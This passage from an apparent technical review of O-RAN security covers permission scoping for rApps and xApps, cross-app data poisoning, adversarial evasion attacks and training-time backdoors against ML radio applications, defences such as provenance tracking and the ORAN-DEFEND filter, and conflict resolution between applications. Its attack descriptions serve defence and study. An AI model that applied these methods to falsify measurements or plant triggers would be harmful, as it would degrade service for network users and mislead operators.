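| Area | 40 cells in the district, plus read-only access to cells just outside it | All other cells |
| Data | Load, power use and number of connected phones for each cell, every 15 minutes | Phone identifiers, records of individual phones, handover records |
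| Policies | Creating, changing and deleting its own policies for moving traffic between the 40 cells | Other applications' policies, and any policy on customer priority or guaranteed speed |
| Configuration | Switching 12 listed cells off and on | Switching any other cell, or changing antennas, transmit power or other settings |
| Duration | Tokens that last one hour | Permanent credentials |

The 12 listed cells add capacity where another cell already provides coverage. If the rApp switched them all off by mistake, service would get slower, but phones should still connect. Listing only cells of this kind probably improves safety more than anything else in the table.

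The operator could then add value limits. For example, it could let the rApp switch off cells only between midnight and 5 a.m., only when fewer than ten phones are connected to the cell, and never more than four at a time. If the rApp wrongly forecast a quiet night on the evening of a stadium concert, the platform would reject the command because hundreds of phones would be connected.

The platform should count the phones from the base station's reports, not from the rApp's own figure. This protection fails if the reports are false, and an application that can write to shared data may be able to falsify them. The limits also don't prevent the handover xApp from moving phones back into a cell that the energy saver is emptying, since both applications would be within their scopes.

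Switching a cell back on should be much easier than switching it off, so the time and number limits shouldn't apply to switching on. If the energy saver's token expires or the operator revokes it while four cells are off, the rApp can no longer switch them back on, so the platform should do it.

If a supplier objects that its model needs handover records to make good forecasts, the operator can test this by running the application on test data with and without them. If the records barely improve the forecasts, the operator has little reason to share them.

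### Keeping the scope narrow

Riggio expects writing and maintaining these rules to burden operators more than the delay from checking tokens. The most common failure is privilege creep, in which an application gets broad permissions during a hurried installation and nobody reviews them afterwards. Riggio recommends reviews at least every three months, with automatic checks whenever an application is updated or its job changes. Certificates need similar attention, because an expired one can cut off a working application.

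When an operator narrows an application's scope, the change must also apply to data the application is already receiving. On the open-source non-real-time controller, an rApp subscribes to a measurement once and the platform then keeps sending it, typically every minute. If the platform checks permission only at the start, the energy saver could keep receiving handover records after the operator removes them from its scope. The platform should recheck existing subscriptions after every scope change and cancel any that are no longer allowed.

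Riggio also notes that the platform isn't required to log each delivery, so after a leak the operator might not be able to tell which application had received the records. Logging deliveries would solve this. The platform also can't monitor what an rApp does with the data it receives, but the operator can block the rApp's connections to outside addresses, since an energy saver that runs entirely on the operator's servers shouldn't need any.

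## Protecting AI applications from false data

The energy saver uses load figures that it didn't measure itself to decide which cells to switch off. If another application can change those figures, it can make a busy cell look empty, and the energy saver will switch it off. Attestation and a narrow scope don't prevent this, because nobody has tampered with the energy saver and its scope covers the command.

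False data also affects ordinary software, but machine learning makes the problem worse. A simple rule that switches off any cell below 10% load goes wrong only if someone falsifies the load figure. A trained model may combine dozens of readings in ways nobody has written down, and small changes to several of them can alter its output.

Evasion attacks use adversarial inputs, which are live readings that someone has altered to mislead a trained model. Training-data poisoning changes the examples the model learns from, so that it learns the wrong thing. Mayhoub and colleagues draw the same distinction, but Gajjar and colleagues describe altering live data as a form of poisoning. The difference matters for recovery because a model fooled by live data works properly again once the readings are correct, while a poisoned model stays wrong until someone retrains or replaces it.

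### A weak application can steer a stronger one

Software-defined networks had this problem before O-RAN did, and without any machine learning. *Cross-App Poisoning in Software-Defined Networking* (Ujcich, Jero and colleagues, 2018) describes two applications on one controller. The first tracks where each computer is connected and is allowed to write those locations to a shared store. The second reads the locations and writes the rules that forward traffic. If an attacker takes over the first and enters a false location, the second will write rules that send traffic to the wrong place, even though the attacker has no permission to change those rules.

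Ujcich and colleagues call this cross-app poisoning. Role-based permissions don't prevent it because they check each request separately and don't track data as it passes between applications. The tracking application is allowed to write locations and the routing application is allowed to write rules, so both requests pass, even if the rules are based on a false location.

To see how common the problem was, the researchers studied the 64 applications supplied with ONOS, an open-source controller. They gave each application only the permissions it needed, then mapped which shared data each could read and write. Many could indirectly reach data they had no permission to change. This alone didn't prove a risk, because an application might not use what it reads to decide what it writes. The researchers therefore traced the data through the source code and found 11 cases, in eight applications,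 where what the application read affected what it wrote.

In another test, on a version of ONOS with role-based permissions switched on, an application without permission to write forwarding rules tricked the forwarding application into installing one that cut off a victim's traffic. The controller's records listed the forwarding application as responsible, so an operator investigating the outage might well have removed the wrong application.

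### Attacks on xApps that detect interference

Several O-RAN experiments have attacked xApps that detect interfering radio signals so that the base station can adapt to them. In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran one of these experiments on a laboratory controller, with a 5G network simulated in MATLAB. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the target's model and controlled a malicious xApp that could change images of the radio signal in a shared database.

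Before the attack, the model classified 98.5% of real recordings and 99.9% of simulated ones correctly. Small changes to the images reduced its accuracy on the simulated set to zero. The base station then used the wrong countermeasures, and the simulated network's capacity fell. The study did not test any defences.

In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea with real radio equipment, including a jammer. They again assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the model and could write to the database. One version of the xApp used images of the radio spectrum, and the other used four performance figures, such as throughput and error rate.

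| Input to the xApp | Normal accuracy | Under attack | Under attack, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum images | 98% | 0% | 96% |
| Performance figures | 97.9% | 3.7% | 98.3% |

During the attack the xApp missed the jammer, so the base station didn't switch to a more robust way of transmitting. Throughput fell and errors rose. In one published example, the altered image looked different to a person, but the model still misclassified it.

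Distillation, the defence in the last column, trains a second model on the first one's probabilities as well as on the correct labels. A probability, such as an image being "80% likely to show interference", gives the second model more information than a plain yes or no, and its outputs should change less abruptly when the input changes slightly. Distillation returned throughput to about its normal level. Chiejina and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data, but it helped much less.

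*Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues, 2024) considers how similar access could affect traffic steering, which moves phones between cells. In its example, one xApp collects measurements and stores them in the shared data layer. A second uses them to predict each phone's throughput, and a third looks for unusual behaviour. A steering xApp combines the results with a policy from an rApp and decides which phones to move, and a fifth xApp sends the commands. Cross-app poisoning is possible because the first xApp's data influence every handover, even though that xApp never commands a base station.

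The paper analyzes such attacks without experiments, so it does not measure how well they would work. It also notes that attackers can use false data for purposes other than degrading service. An attacker might change a user's records and watch how the steering responds, to learn whether the model was trained on that person's data or to copy the model.

### Attackers who cannot see the model

An attacker is unlikely to have full knowledge of the model, since a supplier would normally keep it secret. *Towards Secure Intelligent O-RAN Architecture* (Karbalaee Motalleb, Benzaïd and colleagues, 2024) describes full knowledge as less realistic than partial or no access to the model.

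Gajjar and colleagues tested how much keeping a model secret protects it. Their attacker could not look inside the model but could read its inputs and decisions, use them to train an imitation, and write altered inputs back to the database. The tests used the same interference xApp as Chiejina and colleagues, on a similar radio testbed.

Secrecy made the attack harder but didn't prevent it. Against the version of the attack fast enough for a live controller, the xApp remained about 99% accurate when the alterations were as large as the largest in the 2024 study. When they were five times as large, accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing. The controller's one-second limit gave little protection because the attacker could do the slow calculations beforehand.

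A second experiment, very close to the running example, targeted a power-saving rApp that switches extra capacity cells on and off according to load. The researchers trained and tested the model on 40 days of load data from a real city's network. With the largest alterations, the best attack that didn't use access to the model caused a wrong decision in 90% of attempts and the attacker's chosen decision in 69%.

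In an emulator, false load figures led the rApp to switch off two of six capacity cells at a busy time. Their users moved to an overlapping coverage cell, which became overloaded, and throughput dropped sharply. A limit on connected phones, like the one in the energy saver's minimal scope, would probably have blocked the command if the attacker couldn't also change the phone count.

Gajjar and colleagues also defeated both of the defences that Chiejina and colleagues had tested. Distillation had worked best in 2024, but this time adversarial training was more effective. A slightly larger alteration was enough to defeat distillation, and defeating adversarial training took only about three times as much extra alteration.

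The difference has plausible explanations. Distillation is meant to hide the signals that show an attacker how to change an input, but an attacker with a good imitation of the model can get those signals from the imitation. Adversarial training also had a better chance in the later study, which trained on alterations of seven sizes, while Chiejina and colleagues used only one. The later study also generated its training examples with the attacker's own imitation model, which a real operator couldn't do. The high accuracies in the 2024 table therefore don't guarantee protection against an attacker who responds to the defence.

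### Backdoors planted during training

The attacks described so far mislead a model that its supplier trained honestly. A dishonest supplier, or someone who interferes with the training, can also plant a backdoor. The model then behaves well until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its measurements. Like hidden code, a backdoor would probably get through an acceptance test.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi et al., 2026) describes a filter to protect xApps that the operator can't retrain or inspect. The operator first runs the xApp in a trusted test cell and records the measurements it receives. The filter learns how these measurements normally vary together, such as how throughput and signal quality tend to rise and fall at the same time. In live use, the filter removes any part of the measurements that doesn't fit these patterns before they reach the xApp.

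Each input covers eight measurements over 20 time steps, or 160 numbers. Let *E* be the set of normal patterns, and let *Δ* be the change that a trigger makes to the input. The filter keeps the part of *Δ* that lies within *E* and removes the rest. Its success therefore depends on the fraction

*η* = (size of the part of *Δ* outside *E*) / (size of *Δ*).

If *η* is 1, the filter removes the trigger completely. If *η* is 0, the whole trigger gets through.

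On recorded O-RAN measurements, the filter restored all of the performance lost to four kinds of backdoor. The researchers had confined the triggers in that test to the part outside *E*, which the filter provably removes, so full recovery was expected. With triggers that resembled normal variation, recovery got worse as *η* fell, and the filter's alarm eventually did no better than chance. A more flexible classifier could still tell these triggers from clean data, so a better detector may be possible.

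The filter might also discard data from real but unusual conditions, such as the crowd at a stadium concert, if nothing similar occurred in the test cell. An operator would need to check this before placing the filter in front of an xApp that has to handle such events.

Attackers need access to the training process to plant a backdoor of this kind, and later access to the live measurements to insert its trigger. If the operator keeps the trigger out of the measurements, the backdoor stays in the model but has no effect.

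### A language model as a detector

False data can also disable the software meant to detect attacks. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025), Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues studied xApps that look for attacks in the messages phones exchange with the network. They assumed that a malicious xApp could replace some letters in the stored messages with lookalikes from other alphabets.

The test data contained 1,016 messages, including 20 attacks, and the researchers altered five of the messages. They tried ten versions of an existing machine-learning detector, and all ten crashed at the first altered message, which stopped detection. A small general-purpose language model, Llama 3.1 8B, processed every message in 0.03 to 0.07 seconds each on a data-centre graphics processor.

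However, the language model was a poor detector. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 0.087 to 0.319 out of 1. Most versions of the older detector scored above 0.75 before the researchers altered any messages. Better results seem likely because nobody had trained the language model for this task and much stronger models now exist, although a larger model might be slower. A detector that reads text could also be vulnerable to instructions hidden in that text.

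The crash itself is simpler to fix. The researchers point out that error handling could prevent it, but they worry that the detector might then skip the altered messages. The software could instead raise an alarm whenever a message name contains a foreign letter, without running any model. Message names come from a fixed list, so a foreign letter is already good evidence of tampering.

### How realistic is the write access?

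All these attacks depend on changing what the target reads, and the O-RAN experiments mostly assume that a malicious application can write to the shared database. The 2024 traffic-steering paper justifies this assumption with a WG11 study, which found that the near-real-time controller's databases lacked authentication or authorisation. The 2025 language-model paper cites a 2024 edition of the same study for a similar finding.

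According to Gajjar and colleagues, WG11's 2025 requirements make both controllers authenticate applications before sharing data with them. In principle, this closes much of the gap. An operator that also set strict permissions would stop an ordinary xApp from rewriting other applications' measurements.

But authentication only establishes which application is writing. The attack still works if the application's role lets it write data that it only needs to read. Gajjar and colleagues therefore assume either that the operator has made this mistake or that the application has a legitimate reason to write some of the data. The first assumption is plausible, and they cite a configuration error that exposed the locations of Virgin Media O2 customers in the UK. However, that error leaked data rather than altering measurements, and it did not involve a RAN controller.

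The second assumption may be harder to avoid. Some applications, like the measurement collector in the traffic-steering example, exist to prepare data for others. Such an application needs write permission to do its job, so if it is malicious, the attack requires no mistake by the operator.

The published studies used simulators, emulators, laboratory radio equipment and recorded data, and none reports an attack of this kind on a commercial network. They show that the models are easy to mislead once an attacker has the necessary access, but not how often an attacker could get that access.

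### Which defences remove the cause?

AI applications are vulnerable to false data when they act on data that a less trusted application can change. Some defences prevent this, while others make the false data less effective or easier to notice.

| Defence | What it does | Main weakness | Removes the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict write permissions | Stops applications from changing data they have no reason to change | The permitted writer may be malicious or wrong | Yes, for all other applications |
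| Data provenance | Records who wrote each value and can block data from untrusted sources | A trusted source may be wrong | Yes, if the controller enforces it |
| Robust training | Makes the model less sensitive to altered inputs | Larger or different alterations still work | No |
| Cross-checking | Compares stored values with the base station's reports | The base station's report may be false | No, but it can reveal changes |

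The operator can start by restricting write permissions so that only one component can write each kind of measurement and the others can only read it. If the operator built that component itself or got it from the platform supplier, third-party applications could not falsify raw measurements. They would still need to write their own results, such as throughput predictions, and any application that relies on those results has to trust them to some extent.

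Provenance tracking handles this better because it follows data through several applications. Ujcich and colleagues built ProvSDN, which records each time an application reads or writes shared data. The operator assigns trust labels to the applications, and each piece of data gets only the labels shared by all the applications that helped produce it. Anything derived from an untrusted contribution is therefore trusted less. In blocking mode, ProvSDN stopped the test attack on the forwarding application. Its records also showed which application had altered the original data, so the operator would no longer blame the wrong one.

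ProvSDN increased the average time to set up a new traffic flow from 11.7 to 29.5 milliseconds. The extra 18 milliseconds would be acceptable for many xApps. Chiejina and colleagues measured about 56 milliseconds for the complete control loop for performance figures, so adding 18 milliseconds would leave it far below one second. Almost all of ProvSDN's processing time was spent preventing applications from calling the controller's internal functions directly, and separate containers might make much of that checking unnecessary. These estimates come from a different kind of controller, so an O-RAN version would need its own tests.

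Ujcich and colleagues acknowledge, however, that an untrusted application could exploit blocking by writing to many pieces of data simply to make them unusable by trusted applications. The handover xApp would then be safe from false measurements but might have no measurements at all. Provenance therefore works best together with strict write permissions.

Dayaratne and colleagues suggest recording provenance for O-RAN training data too, possibly with a blockchain to make the records hard to alter. A blockchain seems unnecessary when one operator runs the controller and can keep a protected log, but recording provenance is a sound idea. If the operator later finds that an application was malicious, it can identify every record the application wrote, remove those records and retrain any model that learned from them. Without provenance, the operator might have to discard months of good data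 as well.

Cross-checking can catch changes made after a measurement leaves the base station, but requesting the measurement again would add delay. In the experiments by Chiejina and colleagues, fetching performance figures took 52 milliseconds, so a second request would roughly double the length of the control loop. Fetching the raw signal for a spectrum image took 272 milliseconds, and doing it twice would bring the loop to about 820 milliseconds, close to the limit. Keeping a protected copy of the first report would avoid most of this delay.

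Comparing the database with the base station's report cannot detect a report that was false from the start. *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder* (2025) describes earlier work on a "Rogue Cell" attack, in which a malicious operator falsifies its network's measurements to mislead traffic steering. The database would then match the false report exactly. Provenance records would correctly identify the base station as the source, but the data would be blocked only if that station was already distrusted.

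Robust training is still useful for cases like this and for attacks that use the radio signal. Gajjar and colleagues cite a study in which attackers misled wireless classifiers with specially made transmissions, without access to the classifiers' internal systems. Database permissions cannot prevent such attacks, because the base station correctly measures a deceptive signal.

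## Settling conflicting commands

The energy saver and the handover application can issue conflicting commands even when their data is accurate and both stay within their scopes. The handover application might move a phone into a cell just before the energy saver switches that cell off. Each command is permitted, but together they make service worse.

*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of conflicting commands on an emulated network. One xApp gave users plenty of radio capacity to raise throughput, and another gave them very little to save energy. When both ran, the allocation swung back and forth. Median throughput was about half of what the first xApp achieved alone, and the network used more capacity than it did under the second alone.

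Conflicting commands were a problem before O-RAN. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traces them to 4G networks, where operators began to run several automatic tuning functions at once. A single vendor usually supplied those functions and could settle conflicts inside its own product, but xApps can come from different suppliers who may know nothing about each other's programs.

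### Three kinds of conflict

The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes direct, indirect and implicit conflicts. The energy saver and the handover application could run into all of them.

In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter to different values. The energy saver lowers a cell's transmit power, and the handover application raises it again to keep a good connection to phones at the cell's edge.

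In an indirect conflict, applications change different parameters with opposite effects. The energy saver lowers the transmit power, which shrinks the cell. The handover application changes the cell's offset, a correction that makes the cell count as stronger or weaker when phones compare it with its neighbours. If it raises the offset, phones from further away connect to the cell while the energy saver is shrinking it.

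In an implicit conflict, the changes don't obviously oppose each other, but together they make the whole network perform worse. For example, the energy saver might switch off a quiet cell while the handover application makes phones stay longer in their current cells to avoid needless handovers. Both applications meet their goals, but the phones from the closed cell crowd into one neighbouring cell and stay there, so new calls in that cell start to fail.

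Researchers disagree on where indirect conflicts end and implicit ones begin. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case*, complain that some papers label one as the other. They treat an implicit conflict as an indirect one that nobody has discovered yet. This distinction is useful because the operator can act on it after an incident. Once the operator learns that a parameter affects blocked calls, it can add the parameter to the list of known causes, and the next such conflict will be indirect.

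A simple program can detect a direct conflict from the commands alone, by checking whether two of them give different values for the same parameter in the same cell. To detect an indirect conflict, it also needs a record that transmit power and offset both move the cell's boundary. It can't detect an implicit conflict by looking up the connection, because nobody has recorded it.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's threat model, in its entry on conflicting rApps, describes all three types of conflict as hard to mitigate because "dependencies are impossible to observe". That is a fair description of implicit conflicts before they happen, although the damage may be visible afterwards in the network's measurements. It is too strong for direct conflicts, and for indirect ones that engineers already understand.

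### Intercepting commands before they reach the base station

Adamczyk and Kliks (2023), in *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC*, designed a component for the near-real-time controller that looks for all three kinds. It handles direct and indirect conflicts before a command takes effect:

1. The message router sends every xApp's control commands to the conflict component instead of straight to the base stations.
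2. The component records the time, the xApp, the parameter, the phone, cell or connection affected, and how long the xApp expects the command to apply.
3. It compares the command with those still in force. If another command sets the same parameter for the same target, the conflict is direct.
4. It also checks whether the parameter belongs to a group known to affect the same part of the network's operation. If another xApp has recently changed a parameter in that group for the same target, the conflict is indirect.
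5. A resolution agent lets the command through, modifies it or blocks it.

The operator can define the groups by hand, take them from a standard or have the software learn them. If a group is missing a parameter, the component will fail to detect conflicts that involve that parameter, and if the groups are too broad, it will block harmless commands.

The component can detect implicit conflicts only after something goes wrong. It monitors figures such as dropped connections, and when one gets worse, it looks for parameters that xApps changed shortly before. Each time it finds a correlation, it adds to a counter for those decisions. When a counter passes a preset threshold, the component reports the xApps to the resolution agent. The same harm may therefore occur several times before the component reports the conflict.

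In their energy-saving paper, Wadud and colleagues use a faster rule that classifies each drop in performance by elimination. If the xApp that made the change isn't the one whose results suffered, and the conflict is neither direct nor indirect, they call it implicit. Their detector took about half a millisecond and was right every time, but they tested it on a model of five invented xApps whose dependencies they had defined. In a live network, performance can also drop for reasons unrelated to any xApp, such as a crowd leaving a stadium, and the rule could then blame whichever xApp had last changed a setting.

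Adamczyk and Kliks settle conflicts in their simulation with a simple priority rule. The operator names one xApp in advance, and that xApp's commands take effect even when they conflict with other commands. The framework would also accept more complex rules.

The framework covers the running example only if both applications are xApps. If the energy saver is an rApp, it switches cells off through the management system, and its commands never pass through this component. Adamczyk and Kliks leave such conflicts to the non-real-time controller and don't specify how it should settle them. They propose that neighbouring near-real-time controllers, which might hand a phone back and forth between their cells, exchange lists of commands in force. The 2026 survey by Wadud and colleagues still found significant gaps in research on conflicts between different levels of control.

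### The cost of giving one application priority

Adamczyk and Kliks simulated 19 base stations and 380 moving users. One xApp managed handovers by adjusting how much stronger a neighbouring cell had to be, and for how long, before a phone moved to it. The other balanced load by changing cell offsets. The conflict was indirect because the xApps changed different settings that all affect where phones change cells.

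When the handover xApp had priority, handovers fell by more than 7%, but more calls were blocked because the load balancer could no longer relieve busy cells. When the load balancer had priority, blocked calls fell by more than 7% and users' average satisfaction rose by 0.7%, but more connections failed because the handover xApp could no longer correct handovers that came too early or too late. The researchers describe the overall drawback as a small negative effect on reliability.

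*Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) reports exact counts from a smaller simulation, in which the losing xApp must also wait for a cooldown period before it can affect the same target again. Each column covers 200 seconds.

| Result | No conflict control | Priority for load balancing | Priority for handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average user satisfaction | 63.27% | 63.02% | 65.50% |
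| Blocked calls | 547 | 508 | 542 |
| Failed radio links | 204 | 217 | 204 |
| All handovers | 5,630 | 5,701 | 5,415 |
| Handovers straight back to the previous cell | 3,371 | 3,476 | 3,273 |

Giving handovers priority produced the better overall result, but the improvement was modest. The paper's summary reports a significant reduction in failed radio links, but its table shows no reduction under one priority and an increase under the other. Each column of the table covers only one 200-second period, so some of the smaller differences might be due to chance.

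Neither simulation tested the detection of implicit conflicts, but both showed that a fixed priority can improve some results and worsen others. An operator therefore has to decide which failures matter more before setting the priority. That decision might change during the day, since blocked calls are probably a bigger concern when a stadium is full, and energy use when it is empty.

### A trial with real phones

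*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested the framework on a laboratory network with real radio transmissions, one base station and three Samsung phones. The base station divided its capacity between two slices, which are parts of the network that serve different groups of users. Every ten seconds, two xApps each set this split. The first favoured the slice with priority users, and the second divided capacity equally.

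With one phone on each slice, both xApps split capacity evenly. A minute later, a third phone joined the priority slice. By the paper's formulas, the first xApp would then give that slice about 58% of capacity, while the second would still give it 50%. The two xApps kept overwriting each other's settings when there was no conflict control. When conflict control was on, the controller always rejected the second xApp's command.

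The researchers did ten runs with conflict control and ten without. Conflict control reduced the average standard deviation of the phones' throughput, a measure of how much it fluctuated, by 78%, from 2.96 to 0.65 megabits per second. Average throughput rose from 14.2 to 15.1 megabits per second, but individual runs ranged from 10.7 to 17.6, so that increase could easily be due to chance.

The gain in stability looks real, but the test was easy because the conflict was direct and the winner was fixed in advance. Once the third phone had joined, the second xApp had no further influence, so the operator could probably have achieved the same stability by uninstalling it. In one run without conflict control, the throughput of the phone on the ordinary slice repeatedly more than doubled and fell back, although the two xApps' allocations for that slice differed by only about eight percentage points.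 Something else in the system may have amplified the effect of that difference.

### Looking for a setting that both can accept

A priority rule picks one application's value even if a value in between would serve both. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *QACM*, look for such a compromise. Each application has a service threshold, the minimum result it should achieve, such as a certain throughput or handover success rate. (For results that should be low, such as power consumption, the threshold is a maximum.)

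When a conflict arises, the controller asks each xApp involved for the range of values it considers best. It combines these into one range, from the lowest value any of them gave to the highest. For each possible value in that range, the xApps predict their own results. The controller converts the predictions to a common scale and chooses the value with the lowest cost:

*cost* = *ζ* × Σ *wᵢdᵢ* − (Σ *sᵢ*)²

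Here *dᵢ* is how far application *i* would miss its threshold, or zero if it meets the threshold. The weight *wᵢ* reflects the application's importance to the operator, and the weights add up to 1. The indicator *sᵢ* is 1 if the application meets its threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The constant *ζ* sets the balance between the first part, which penalises shortfalls, and the second, which rewards satisfying more applications.

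The paper presents QACM as a way to satisfy as many applications as possible, but its numerical examples set *ζ* to 1,000, which usually makes the first part far outweigh the second. With two equally weighted applications, the second part can contribute at most 4, which a shortfall of only 0.008 would cancel out. In practice, the method mostly minimises the total weighted shortfall.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the energy saver and the handover application are both xApps that set the same cell's transmit power. Each predicts its result on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Both have a threshold of 0.70 and a weight of one half, and *ζ* is 1,000.

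| Transmit power | Energy saver's result | Handover application's result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 watts | 0.95 | 0.45 | 124 |
| 20 watts | 0.85 | 0.65 | 24 |
| 30 watts | 0.75 | 0.75 | −4 |
| 40 watts | 0.40 | 0.90 | 149 |

Without conflict control, the last command takes effect, so the power could jump between 10 and 40 watts. Giving the energy saver priority keeps the power at 10 watts, where the handover application falls 0.25 short of its threshold and the cost function equals 1,000 × ½ × 0.25 − 1² = 124. Giving the handover application priority sets the power to 40 watts, where the energy saver falls 0.30 short. QACM sets the power to 30 watts, where both applications meet their thresholds and the cost function equals 0 − 2² = −4.

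If the operator raised the handover threshold to 0.80, no setting would satisfy both. QACM would still choose 30 watts, leaving a shortfall of 0.05. If handovers were essential, the operator could give the handover application a higher weight.

In one simulation in the QACM paper, an energy-saving xApp and a coverage xApp requested different transmit power settings. QACM chose a setting that put power consumption exactly at its threshold and throughput 3% below its threshold. A game-theory method that doesn't use thresholds left throughput 39% below that level.

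The energy-saving paper by Wadud and colleagues is closer to the running example. It ran 500 simulations of four base stations and 100 users, in which an energy saver and a handover xApp conflicted over transmit power. QACM delivered 90% to 100% more data per unit of energy than a priority rule that favoured either xApp. Compared with no conflict control, QACM reduced failed links by about 17% and handovers by 2.2%.

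QACM was more efficient than simply obeying the energy saver, which had asked for 3 dBm, or about 2 milliwatts. That is less than a home Wi-Fi router transmits, and a cell at that power uses little energy but also delivers little data. The handover xApp had asked for 50 dBm, or 100 watts, about 50,000 times as much. Almost any compromise would look good compared with two such extreme requests.

The comparison with the other methods is also unclear. The handover xApp made the last request, so the power should have ended up at 50 dBm both without conflict control and with priority for handovers. Yet the paper reports noticeably fewer failed links with priority. Perhaps the xApps kept overwriting each other's settings during the uncontrolled runs, but the paper doesn't describe the experiment in enough detail to tell.

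QACM's main weakness is that it relies on accurate predictions. Wadud and colleagues used simple prediction models and acknowledge that results in a real network also depend on changing conditions. Neither of their radio network simulations tested QACM on an actual controller. The number of calculations also grows with the number of applications and possible settings, which could make it hard to finish within the one-second limit.

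### Testing for conflicts before installation

The operator can avoid some conflicts by giving applications scopes that don't overlap, but banning every possible overlap would rule out many useful combinations. Brach del Prever and colleagues point out that two applications might conflict when the network is busy but not when it is quiet.

The PACIFISTA system runs each application in a test environment under various conditions and records its decisions and the network's performance. It then builds a graph that links applications to the parameters they control, and parameters to the measurements they affect. Two applications could conflict if their links lead to the same parameter or measurement.

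To estimate how serious the conflict would be, PACIFISTA compares the two applications' records. For each parameter or measurement, it plots a curve showing what share of the recorded values fell at or below each level. It then measures the distance between the applications' curves, *F*₁ and *F*₂, in two ways:

- The **Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance** is the largest vertical gap between the curves, max |*F*₁ − *F*₂|.
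- The **integral distance** is √((1/*L*) ∫ |*F*₁ − *F*₂|), where *L* is the range of values. It takes account of the whole area between the curves.

Both measures run from 0 to 1. The first is good at detecting conflicts, but it barely reflects their size once the curves no longer overlap. In one test, two pairs of xApps scored 0.98 and 1.00 on it, although the second pair's choices were much further apart. Their integral distances were 0.49 and 0.81.

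PACIFISTA combines the distances for the measurements the operator cares about into a severity score. The operator sets the highest score it will tolerate and ranks the applications by importance. PACIFISTA then goes down the ranking and leaves out any application that would conflict too severely with one it has already accepted.

The researchers tested this with one emulated base station and six phones. At a tolerance of 0.25, the first of five xApps could run with only one of the others. That pairing reduced broadband users' throughput by 16%, whereas one of the excluded xApps would have reduced it by about 32%. A tolerance of 0.5 allowed more combinations. The same conflict could also help other users, since an xApp that took capacity from broadband users shortened the queues for those who needed fast responses.

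These five xApps chose capacity allocations at random around preset averages, so they were convenient for testing the scoring but not much like commercial products. Three trained xApps from earlier research had similar goals and conflicted much less.

The amount of testing could become a problem as the number of applications grows. PACIFISTA compares applications in pairs, so twelve applications make 66 pairs, and the operator should examine each pair under every important condition. The calculation took only about twenty seconds in the prototype, but collecting good test data probably takes much longer, and the operator has to do it again after an update that changes an application's behaviour. A pairwise check could also miss a conflict that arises only when three applications run together.

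### Predicting conflicts with newer AI

*Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) identifies another gap in systems that detect conflicts before deployment. They can warn that two applications will conflict, but cannot verify whether the resulting loss of performance would be tolerable. Brach del Prever and colleagues had left predicting the effect on performance for future work.

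*ZODIAC* (2026) uses a diffusion model, a kind of generative AI best known for making images, to infer the conditions under which separately developed xApps would clash in combinations nobody has tested. The operator can then recreate those conditions in a simulator or testbed to check whether the conflict is real. This check is important because, according to the paper, naively joining models of individual xApps can produce physically impossible behaviour and false conflicts.

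Other researchers train neural networks on examples of conflicts. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes one, GRAPHICA, that predicts all three kinds of conflict and identifies the xApps responsible. The paper's own method resolves direct conflicts using a digital twin, a software copy of the radio network for trying out changes. As its title suggests, the method accounts for how accurate the copy is. Using a twin that doesn't reproduce a real cell's coverage could result in high confidence in the wrong compromise.

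*Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) proposes coordinating rApps' policies and handling their conflicts with several AI agents, which are programs built on language models that choose their own steps. It points out that earlier methods for use before deployment are only as accurate as the test profiles, learned graphs or estimates behind them. Policies state goals, which a language model could compare. It might detect a likely conflict between "keep this district's cells lightly loaded" and "switch off half of them at midnight", even though the two policies share no parameter. rApps also operate on a slower timescale, which leaves time for the model to run.

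A language model is less likely to foresee an implicit conflict from the policies alone, because the connection depends on how radio signals and people move through a particular district. Its prediction is best treated as a reason to run a test. The operator would also want to know how many conflicts the model misses, but suitable test data is scarce. Wadud and colleagues reviewed 106 papers and found a lack of labelled conflicts and of complete tests on implicit ones. They also found significant gaps in checking whether a conflict was gone after the controller settled it.

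Some researchers propose avoiding conflicts by changing the applications. One approach trains xApps to cooperate, but their suppliers have to design them for it and share data. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* describes another approach, which merges several AI xApps into a single model. This would prevent them from sending contradictory commands but make containment harder, because the operator could no longer remove one supplier's application or tell which had caused a bad decision.

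### When the conflict is deliberate

All these methods assume that no application is malicious. The O-RAN Alliance's threat model also covers malicious conflicts, in entry T-xApp-02. In its example, an attacker who already has an xApp on the controller uses it to issue commands that contradict the base station's own decisions, which disrupts service. The entry gives no measurements, but it explains that these decisions can clash because the division of work between the controller and the base station isn't clearly defined.

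A conflict component that compares only xApps' commands wouldn't detect this, because the base station's internal decisions never pass through it. An operator could reduce the damage by limiting how often any application may change the same setting and defining which decisions only the base station may make.

A priority rule helps against a malicious xApp that ranks below the application it is trying to disrupt. The controller rejects the malicious xApp's conflicting commands and logs which application sent them. But if the malicious xApp ranks higher, it wins every dispute, and a cooldown would keep the honest application from correcting the result. When assigning priorities, the operator should therefore consider how thoroughly it has vetted each application as well as how important the application's job is.

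A harmful command also might not conflict with any other command. If a malicious energy-saving application switches off a busy cell that no other application is controlling, the component that settles conflicts finds none and lets the command through, although value limits would still stop it.

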